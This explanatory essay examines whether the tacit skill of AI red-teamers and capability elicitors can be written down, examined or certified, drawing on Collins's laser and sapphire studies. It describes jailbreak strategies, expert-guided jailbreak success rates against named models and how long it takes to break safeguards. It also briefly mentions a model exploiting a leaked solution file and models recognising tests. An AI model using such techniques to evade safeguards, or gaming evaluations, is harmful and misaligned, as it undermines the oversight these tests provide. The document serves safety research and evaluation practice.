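# Tacit skill in red-teaming and capability elicitation, and how far it can be written down, examined and certified

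## What red-teamers and elicitors do, and what tacit knowledge means

Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system, as an adversary or a careless user might, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Capability elicitation means working on a trained model, with prompts, tools, software, computing budget or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), to make it show what it can do. Both inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that red-teaming appears in the published safety documents of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses elicitation to avoid underestimating what models can do, and calls it "part science, part craft" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*.

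Red-teamers and elicitors often say they learned by practice and by sitting next to someone better at the work. If they are right, this is a problem for people who rely on their reports, because a report that a model cannot do something dangerous is only as reliable as the tester's skill, which readers cannot directly inspect. How far that skill can be written down or examined depends on what it consists of.

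### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a small independent organisation has two weeks with a new model and must report whether the model can break into a poorly defended computer network without human help. Most of the steps and mishaps in this invented case come from guidance that working evaluators have published.

To choose tasks, the person in charge, the elicitor, first needs a threat model: a description of the system, who might misuse it and the harm that would follow. CSET compares this to a bank hiring people to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who would talk a clerk into opening the door, it gives them personnel files. The elicitor could test whether the model finds flaws in web servers, guesses passwords, or moves from one captured machine to the next, but she can't test all of these in two weeks.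 The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* to define precisely what they want to measure and to avoid tests that are too easy or too hard to separate one model from another. This advice is sound, but the elicitor must still decide where to probe.

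She settles on 40 tasks and divides them as the Network recommends: a handful for free experiment (she takes 3), 70 to 80 per cent for tuning her methods (28), and the rest for the final score (9). She does not look at those last 9 until the end, because if she adjusted her prompts on the same tasks she reports, her score would partly reflect those adjustments.

A bare language model only returns text, so she builds a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Hers provides a command line and summarises earlier steps when the record grows too long for the model to take in. A harness is the software that runs the model on the tasks, records what it does and grades it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for this software and "agent harness" for the scaffold, so "harness" may mean different things in different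 reports. She writes a prompt, sets a budget for how much text the model may produce on each task, and starts the run.

The model solves 2 of the 28 tuning tasks. She reads the transcripts of the 26 failures, which are full logs of the instructions, model output, tool calls and grading. In six, her own code had cut off the end of the instructions. In five, the model refused on ethical grounds. In four, it submitted its first answer with most of its budget unspent, and in three, it checked every step so carefully that the budget ran out. In the other eight, it misunderstood how part of the network worked.

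METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol that sorts such failures. It classes the cut-off instructions, the refusals and the hasty answers as "spurious" because a small fix removes them and they don't reflect the model's ability. The excessive checking is a "tradeoff" because fixing it for this task might hurt performance on another. The misunderstandings are "real". METR wants evaluators to repair spurious failures even in the final run, but to work on real ones only during tuning and leave any that remain afterwards.

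By that sorting, much of her 2 out of 28 is an artifact, meaning it comes from a fault or shortcut in the test and not from the ability she set out to measure. Artifacts can change scores a lot. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher at Anthropic found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random elements that made exact reproduction impossible, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer on file was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95 per cent.

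To judge which failures are real, an elicitor can use METR's test for bad habits of the model. An error passes the test if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. The test works well enough for refusals once she has found them, but finding them can be hard. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a set of hacking challenges on which models scored unexpectedly low. Reading transcripts by hand, they saw models decline key steps as "too dangerous". They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few cases and missed others because models worded their refusals differently, especially across model generations.

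The eight misunderstandings are harder to classify. The model may lack the concept, or a better tool or one more sentence in the prompt might have got it past the difficulty. METR counts a failure as real when it has no obvious fix, and includes cases where the ideal tooling would take much labour to identify. But a fix that is obvious to an experienced elicitor may not be obvious to a beginner. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also warns that an evaluator who wrongly treats failures as spurious may overstate the model's ability.

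She repairs the code, rewords the tasks until the model stops refusing, adds a reminder of the remaining budget, and lets the model produce several answers and pick the best. The score rises to 15, and after four more days to 17. Under METR's protocol, she should stop when no spurious failures remain and she has worked on either every major type of failure, or the five most important causes if new types keep emerging. To apply this rule, she must decide what counts as a type of failure and which types are major. She would report the same score of 17 whether she stopped because she had run out of ideas or because the model had reached its limit.

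In the final run the model solves 6 of the 9 reserved tasks, including the hardest, but fails an easy one. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking closely at this pattern, and at successes that took suspiciously few steps. She reads the transcript of the hardest task and finds that the model used a solution file somebody had left in the test environment. She discards the result, fixes the environment and runs the task again. The model fails, which lowers its score to 5 of 9. She would find it harder to decide whether to believe a success that began with a lucky guess, or a failure by a model that may have recognised that it was being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

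Finally she writes the report, listing the settings she tried and discarded and giving a reason for each remaining failure. METR also wants her to state that she knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, meaning that another team probably could not do much better. It proposes to check such statements afterwards by having another team try to do better. When METR gave this advice in 2024, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

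### How red-teaming differs from elicitation

Red-teaming looks for bad behaviour, whereas elicitation looks for the limit of a model's ability. Suppose that a company puts the same model into a public chat service and hires a red team to find out whether a stranger could talk it into helping with a break-in. If the model refuses, the safeguard has worked, and the refusal is a finding. The elicitor had to get past refusals, because she wanted to know what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguard.

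Red-teaming and elicitation overlap in practice. An elicitor may use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, to reach the ability behind them. A red-teamer who extracts a harmful answer may still need to know whether the answer would work. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that red-teaming had no agreed best practices, and CSET observed that people often use the two terms interchangeably. This confusion does harm when a reader mistakes the result of one for the result of the other. For example, a model that refuses every request from a red team may still be fully able to carry them out.

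According to CSET, red-teamers can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Similarly, one genuine success in elicitation shows that a model has an ability, but a hundred failures may only reflect the limits of the person trying. The tester's skill therefore matters most when a report finds nothing worrying.

The term "red team" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from early nineteenth-century Prussian war games to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that turned an ad hoc practice into a taught method. AI red-teamers are a more varied group than army officers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts the participants in earlier exercises into expert red-teamers,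 experts in other fields, and crowdworkers. The exercises ranged from fewer than a hundred people to more than a thousand. A claim about "the skill of red-teamers" may therefore hold for only some of these groups.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is that most people can pick an acquaintance's face out of a crowd but could not say which features they recognized it by.

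In a 1945 lecture, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He was attacking the view that acting skilfully means consulting truths and then applying them. He argued that a strong chess player could teach a weak one every maxim he can think of, and the pupil could recite them all and still play badly. A person can apply a maxim well or stupidly. If applying it well required a second maxim, the person would have to apply that one well too, and so on without end.

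METR's stopping rule has this problem. It requires the elicitor to deal with the major types of failure, so she must already be able to recognise one. A further rule could define "major", but she would then need judgment to apply that rule. Ryle's argument does not make maxims useless, though, and the weak player may well improve with them. Nor does it establish how much judgment remains once people have written down all they can, which is what matters in practice.

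Polanyi's remark also concerns only what the knower can tell, so someone else may be able to write the knowledge down. In the 1980s the Japanese company Matsushita wanted to make a home bread-making machine but could not mechanise the kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She had to work beside him to discover this, but the company's engineers could then design a machine that made the same movement, which took them a year.

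The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but has not been, because people keep it secret, recording it would take too much work, or nobody has noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains, so people need practice to acquire it. Collective tacit knowledge can be acquired only by living in a community.

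In AI testing, knowledge that seems tacit may simply be secret. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews with 22 practitioners rather than observation of their work, partly because red-teaming in industry often takes place in confidential settings. Dubois and colleagues remark that much of the knowledge about reading evaluation logs is in blog posts and internal reports. So when a red-teamer says that no manual contains what she knows, the reason may be that it is hard to put into words, that her employer keeps the manual private, or that nobody has had time to write one.

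### Writing down, examining and certifying

Codification means turning knowledge into rules, protocols, checklists, curricula or software that others can use without the person who had it. Auditors want this because a newcomer can learn a written method without years of apprenticeship, an examiner can set questions on it, and a second team can repeat the work to see whether it gets the same answer. Outsiders can also hold the tester to a written method. This matters a lot in AI, where a developer that tests its own model may prefer to find little dangerous ability. If the decision to stop at 17 rests on the elicitor's feel for the model, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is weak or the search was half-hearted. METR tries to reduce this problem by letting a third party review the transcripts of failed runs, and it treats a score that falls after researchers have excluded or repeated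 runs as a sign of gaming.

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while METR was thinking of something more like a protocol, with warning signs and steps for removing spurious failures. On that view, the written part of an evaluation must include instructions for the people who run it. Such instructions are still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

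Writing the skill down can also distort the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading pushes evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. A checklist could have the same effect on elicitors if they test only what it lists.

People who discuss whether testing skill is tacit tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether anyone can write the skill down. The second is whether an examiner can tell who has it, which does not require a written account, just as a panel can audition violinists without a theory of good playing. The examiner does need some way to recognise success. In AI testing, the cleanest way is to check the tester's finding against ground truth, a known right answer, but nobody has that for an ordinary new model.

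The remaining question is whether a body can certify the skill, that is, vouch for a tester to strangers who did not see the examination. It needs an agreed standard, a reason for strangers to trust it, and some view of how long a pass stays valid when the models change every few months. Certification is separate from examination, since a body can award a certificate for attendance and a laboratory can examine testers soundly without certifying them. For now, recruiters can judge red-teamers by the signals CSET lists, which are education, career experience, research impact and reputation in the community. CSET calls these signals noisy, and all of them are easier to interpret for someone already in that community.

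## Building lasers from written instructions, and three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins came to his three kinds of tacit knowledge by asking physicists how their laboratories had learned to build the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. Physicists in the late 1960s wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at higher pressure an electric current tends to arc through the gas instead of exciting it evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the laser instead of along it. It kept the device secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

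In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, two of them government laboratories and five university departments (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories where the technique came from. He gave the laboratories invented names, including "Origin" for the Canadian one where the laser was invented and "Grimbledon" for the British defence laboratory.

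The British builders had many written sources. *New Scientist* ran a note on the laser in January 1970, the first journal article followed in June, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. There were also preprints and internal reports. Several laboratories tried to build the laser from such sources, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded with written sources alone. Those that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

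Secrecy explains part of this. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a scientist at Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered little. The universities feared that better-equipped rivals would take their ideas, whereas Grimbledon was well ahead of them and had little to lose by helping. The failure of the early articles is therefore weak evidence of what a full and honest description could have done.

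Secrecy can't explain everything, because the successful builders didn't fully understand their own machines. One had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. At another laboratory, success depended on a transformer's inductance, which builders then considered insignificant. A scientist from Origin spotted this dependence only because of his previous experience. A British group that entered the field later built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up.

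Written instructions could also lead builders to aim for more precision than the laser needed. One source laboratory supplied correct equations for the curved surface of the electrodes, but they didn't show how much error the laser would tolerate, and the laboratory gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

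A later article came closer to a complete description, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call changed the electrode material from aluminium to graphite. Collins published before anyone knew whether this laser worked. His study therefore lacks the most important test, which is whether a competent stranger can follow a complete description without speaking to its authors. He had also chosen a new experimental field partly because tacit knowledge would be easier to see there, and he warned that the field was not typical of science.

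Collins wrote the paper before he had heard of tacit knowledge, and added the term after a referee told him that this was his subject. In 1975 he published a second paper with R. G. Harrison, a physicist who had built a TEA laser. He later described Harrison building another, which also failed to work at first. Early builders had copied the short wire to the upper electrode from working lasers before anyone realised its length mattered. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins concluded that such knowledge passes between people unpredictably and without their noticing, and a builder could show he had it only by producing a working laser.

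### Measuring the ring of sapphire

Collins's other well-known case concerns measurements of sapphire. Physicists planning new gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that would ring for a long time if struck. They describe this property by the quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in a vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried.

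To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing and records how fast the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air lowers the reading, so mistakes tend to make Q too low. This gave Western physicists some reason to believe the Russian figures, although they couldn't rule out that the Moscow group had better crystals.

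*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows the Glasgow group's attempts. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The group tried 20 different suspensions on it over three weeks but never got a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because they had watched him work. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million.

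Most of what the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov was mundane. They had hung their crystals on steel piano wire, and he used fine Chinese silk. His threads were also much shorter, so they were less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each trial run. The thread also needed a trace of grease, which he sometimes applied by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Grease from some of the Glasgow physicists worked better than grease from others, and they recorded a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease" in the laboratory notebook.

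The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value. Checkhov would keep measuring for days, making tiny changes, before he believed a figure.

Some of Checkhov's method was already in print, but readers did not know how much weight to give it. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, mentions pork fat at the points where the thread touches the crystal. It also contains a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic.

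The case is not clear-cut. The crystal that Checkhov left behind was a poor one, so Glasgow's failure with it is weak evidence about skill. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire, so it was possible to succeed without learning from Moscow in person. But Glasgow also obtained a high Q from an American-grown crystal, and one of its physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. These results are good evidence that the high readings came from the Russian technique and not just from Russian sapphire.

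### Why knowledge stays untold

*New Work on Tacit Knowledge* (Kiesling, 2010) quotes a 2010 magazine piece in which Collins wrote that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is". In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins tries to remove some of the mystery by starting from explicit knowledge. He calls anything that carries a pattern, such as a page of print or a recording, a "string", and he counts knowledge as explicit if strings can convey it. When strings don't convey some piece of knowledge, he asks what prevents them.

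Relational tacit knowledge stays tacit because of how people deal with one another. His subtypes of it largely match the list he had drawn up for the sapphire study, and the two laboratory cases include examples.

| Subtype | Example from the laboratories | What would bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Early laser articles left out what a rival would need | Willingness to share |
| Ostensive (shown by pointing) | The right amount of grease on a thread | A demonstration |
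| Logistically demanding (too costly to transmit) | Journals lack room for every setting and failed run | Space and staff time |
| Mismatched salience | Moscow didn't think to mention the short thread, and Glasgow didn't think to ask | Each side watching the other work |
| Unrecognised | Nobody knew that the transformer's inductance mattered | Better understanding of the device |

Nothing about this knowledge prevents people from making it explicit, but a laboratory still couldn't write all of it down at once, because a new experiment has no fixed list of details that might matter. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks that Collins passes over this category too quickly. A secret is tacit only in relation to particular people and circumstances, and Lynch takes this to show how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit is. His criticism is fair, especially because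 most of the obstacles in Collins's own cases were relational.

For somatic tacit knowledge, the bodily kind, Collins takes an example from Polanyi, balancing on a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the physics of this fits in one line. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ from the vertical while moving at speed v, it must follow a curve of radius r such that

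1/r = g tan θ / v²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A beginner who memorises the formula will still fall off, because nobody can measure the angle, do the sum and turn the handlebars in time. Collins regards this as a limit on human speed. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, a bicycle would topple about two and a half times as slowly, and with a fast enough brain or weak enough gravity a person might ride by following instructions. Engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles. So scientists can describe the skill and machines can use the description, but people have to practise.

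This example exposes a weakness in the definition. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) argues that Collins confuses knowledge with what it is about. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but it doesn't follow that the rider's knowledge has become explicit. The objection matters less to someone who wants to train riders, since both sides agree that nobody learns to ride from the formula.

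Riding in traffic also takes collective tacit knowledge, the kind that comes from living in a community. A cyclist must know when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which differs between cities and changes over time. Language is the other standard example. Collins doubts that anyone can make such knowledge fully explicit, because the community keeps changing what counts as correct and because, as Ryle had argued, someone must judge whether a written rule fits each new case. He also doubted that machines could acquire it without taking part in social life. Language models, which learn largely from text, have since weakened his language example. They write fluently without having grown up in any community, although that doesn't prove they can judge what is appropriate in situations unlike those in their training data.

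### Talking like an expert

Collins and his colleague Robert Evans later developed the idea of interactional expertise, which is command of a specialist group's language without the ability to do the group's work. People acquire it by talking at length with the group's members, as Collins had done over years among gravitational-wave physicists. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

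The result means that a candidate could pass an examination in a craft by answering questions and still be unable to build anything. The failed go-betweens in the laser study may have been in this position. But a person who has never built a laser may learn enough to follow builders' arguments and ask them good questions. An examining board could therefore include some people who don't practise the craft, provided that candidates have to produce something that works.

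### Whether codifying pays

Economists had also taken up the word "tacit", and some thought their colleagues used it too freely. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that much of what people call tacit is merely uncodified. Codifying it means developing the terms, writing a manual and keeping it up to date, which is worthwhile only if enough people will use the manual for long enough. They also warn that an observer may miss an existing manual because experts who learned from it years ago no longer open it. Their framework, which *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* applies, runs from fully codified knowledge to knowledge that nobody can articulate, but they consider the latter of little interest to economics.

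Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied in *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002) that people can rarely turn a whole body of knowledge into text without changing it, and that more codification isn't always progress. They also distinguished know-what and know-why from know-how and know-who. Ducatel (1998), in *Learning and skills in the Knowledge Economy*, had treated know-what and know-why as mainly codified, and know-how and know-who as tacit. Know-who mattered to the laser builders. One link between two North American laboratories arose because a scientist at one had been best man at the wedding of somebody at the other.

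Collins can accept the economists' argument for most relational knowledge. He disagrees with them about somatic and collective knowledge, because spending more on manuals wouldn't remove the need for practice or membership in the group.

The laser study gives the economists a good deal of support. If someone had published a sentence saying that banister rail would do, a laboratory could have avoided months of wasted work. Origin also lost time because the knowledge was unwritten. One of the inventors told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that requests for talks and conference appearances halted his development programme for a full year. A thorough manual might have spared him some of that. But Origin would have had to do the writing while its rivals gained from it, so a manual could be worthwhile overall but not for the only people able to write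 it.

The economists' account fits less well where the people with the knowledge wanted to share it. Two Canadian firms bought patent rights to versions of the laser, so their suppliers had a commercial reason to help them. The firms received both engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. This suggests that even paying customers needed more than documents, but it doesn't prove it, because the consultancy may have covered improvements to the design.

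Unrecognised knowledge is a more serious difficulty. In 1970 a laboratory could not have explained the role of an inductance that it considered unimportant, however much it was paid. Research would have uncovered that role at some price, but the laboratory would then have been paying for a discovery rather than for someone to write down what it already knew. Such discoveries accumulated, and by 1974 Maggs was trying to combine all the current knowledge of TEA laser design in a single machine (*A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, 1976).

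Collins's boldest claim also goes beyond his evidence. In 1974 he asserted that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle". He argued from algebra that a list of the permitted uses of the symbol x would never end, and that a pupil who had it still wouldn't know how to use x next time. That argument may be right, but neither the laser study nor the sapphire study establishes it. Collins says the most deeply tacit kind of knowledge played no major part in the sapphire case, because the Scottish and Russian physicists already shared the language of their science. Pinch (2013) likewise questions whether some of Collins's examples support his conclusions. The two studies do support a narrower claim, that in a young craft, contact with someone who has succeeded conveys things that existing documents leave out.

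### What money and openness can buy

The cases suggest that in any laboratory craft, deliberate concealment is the easiest obstacle to remove once people no longer gain from keeping secrets. Money can cover the expense of transmitting knowledge, and it can pay for visits, which solve most problems of pointing and mismatched salience. The visits have to be with people who can do the work, and one visit may not be enough, as Glasgow found. Newcomers who claim that a craft is unteachable should first check whether anyone has tried these remedies, and the same check should be applied to red-teamers' accounts of their own skill.

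Unrecognised knowledge takes longer to write down. As physicists understand a device better, they learn which of their habits matter and can record them, and manufacturers may eventually build the skill into equipment that anyone can switch on. But Collins points out that as long as a science keeps developing, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them. A craft whose equipment changes every few months would therefore always have a good deal of unrecognised knowledge, however freely people shared what they knew.

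Even with complete instructions, a trainee has to practise for herself, though a laboratory can pay for her time. Learning to judge what the community would accept as careful work takes even longer, and that knowledge can disappear if the community breaks up. Sociologists have raised this worry about nuclear weapons designers.

Collins proposes one easy improvement to written reports: stating how hard the work was. His example entry records 17 months and around 165 runs before the first success, and about 7 runs for most new samples since. Nobody could learn to grease a thread from this entry, but a reader who had failed 20 times could see that this was normal. Without such figures, a newcomer may give up too early or conclude that the original result was false.

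Laser builders also had a clear test of success that many crafts lack, because a working laser produces a beam. When experimenters dispute what the right result is, they can't use the result to judge who did the experiment properly, yet they need to know whose experiment to trust before they can settle the dispute. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Opening the laboratories and publishing every setting would help the two sides see where their methods differ, but to prove its competence, either side would need a test whose answer both had accepted in advance.

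## How red-teamers describe their own skill

A red-teamer who gets a harmful answer out of a model has proof of her skill, much as a laser builder did when his laser produced a beam. One who finds nothing can offer only an account of how she searched. Three groups of researchers have collected such accounts in interviews, and Microsoft's red team has published lessons from its own work. These sources show fairly well how people probe a model, but they are weaker evidence of how good anyone is at it, because none of the interviewers measured how often a participant's hunches were right.

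### The people behind the accounts

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports the earliest interviews, held with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers approached the most active contributors to online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one for further names. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm. Few belonged to a formal red team, because such teams barely existed. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an explanation from what participants say instead of testing a hypothesis. After the first interview, they also asked people to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud, which can bring out knowledge that a direct question would miss.

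Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, so their accounts are more useful as evidence about working conditions than about what experienced red-teamers know.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Adriana Alvarado Garcia, Ruyuan Wan and two colleagues invited 76 people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful output). They interviewed 22, of whom 15 were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The researchers acknowledge that observation could have uncovered "the tacit and embodied aspects of data work". They chose interviews partly because of confidentiality and partly because they wanted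 to hear people's reasons. To discourage flattering recollections, they read each participant's papers and datasets beforehand and asked about particular decisions. Interviewing was a sensible choice for their purposes, but it leaves the study weakest on what practitioners know and can't put into words.

Microsoft's team has far more practice than most of these interviewees, having carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from that work, including that the human element is crucial. As human red-teamers, they have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and they support it with case studies, not with a comparison of results with and without skilled people.

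### Guessing where a model will fail

One person Inie and colleagues interviewed said much of his work came down to "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Microsoft's team has turned part of this judgment into rules. It starts from the harm a product could cause and works backwards to how an attacker, or an ordinary user by accident, might cause it. It also considers what the model can do. A small model that can't read encoded messages can't be misled by them, so testers needn't spend time on such attacks.

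A newcomer could learn both rules in an afternoon, but they only narrow the search. Microsoft's team tried various approaches on a model that accepted images as well as text before learning that its safeguards were much weaker for images. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that when a prompt produces harmful content, they have little insight into why it worked or what other prompts would have the same effect.

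In Collins's scheme, most of this guesswork is relational tacit knowledge, specifically what he calls unrecognised knowledge. Testers are like the laser builders who didn't know that their transformer's inductance mattered. Nobody yet knows enough to write down which features of a prompt make a model fail, although nothing about human bodies or communities would prevent someone from doing so.

Some evidence suggests that experts guess much better than chance. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, gathered more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or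 cybersecurity.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random attempts | Found in 500 expert-guided attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attempt, the experts succeeded about 12 times as often as chance on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. The techniques were all public, so the experts' advantage came from knowing how to combine them. The comparison would be less impressive if many of their successes were close variants of one another, and FAR.AI published it in a press release about its own product. Even so, a gap of this size is hard to explain without some skill.

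Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people tried to get past models' safeguards. Even participants without technical training often succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

### Varying the approach

When one prompt fails, a red-teamer tries another, and interviewees often spoke of having a toolbox for this. One rejected the comparison because people know what a tool does, whereas he had a pile of "powders and potions" with unknown contents. From recorded video interviews, Inie and colleagues nevertheless identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including persuasion, role-play and inventing fictional worlds. Later researchers, working from other data, produced largely overlapping lists. A few outsiders were therefore able to write down much of what these red-teamers knew.

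The practitioners had not written down their skill themselves, mainly because they kept poor records. They picked up ideas from screenshots on Twitter and Reddit and in chat groups, and one of them credited the community with "heuristics". Another thought the active core was perhaps a dozen people. To help others, some collected and annotated examples in blog posts. But most had no orderly way of storing their prompts or the model's replies, and many thought they should have one. Even one professional team, which had planned to work from an academic framework, went back to "square one" and built a new set of tools in the same way as hobbyists on Twitter. This is a plain case of relational knowledge. People could have recorded it and were mostly happy to share it, but recording it would have been a chore.

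A tester with a list of 35 techniques still has to decide which one to try next. Inie and colleagues compare this choice to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, in which a practitioner treats each move as a small experiment and revises the plan based on the result. One participant described reading a reply, looking for what had gone wrong and working backwards to a better prompt. A trainee could learn some of this by watching him, as the Glasgow physicists learned by watching Checkhov. It is unclear whether anyone could then extract a rule from it, but nobody seems to have made a sustained attempt, as Tanaka did with the baker.

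Red-teamers also face a problem that laser builders did not, because a note describing an attack on a model may stop being true once the developer has read it. Banister rail will do for an electrode however many people read about it. By the time Inie and colleagues published, many of the techniques they had watched no longer worked on the most popular models, partly because people had shared them so openly. An expert who helped to test a Chinese government chatbot told Ren and colleagues that his manager wanted him to use his imagination because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online.

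Inie and colleagues found that red-teaming techniques went out of date faster than the broader strategies behind them. This is how things should work for a developer that wants a safer model, but it also means that the most specific pages of a manual will go out of date first. A manual of strategies would stay useful for longer, but it would leave more to the reader's judgment.

### Persisting

In the winter of 2022–23, most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. One described falling into "a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two. Getting past some safeguards now takes much more patience.

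Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time his team needed to break some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure for certain kinds of malicious request, a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies said that, within a single model, his team needed about 5 hours to get answers on biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. In 2026 the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

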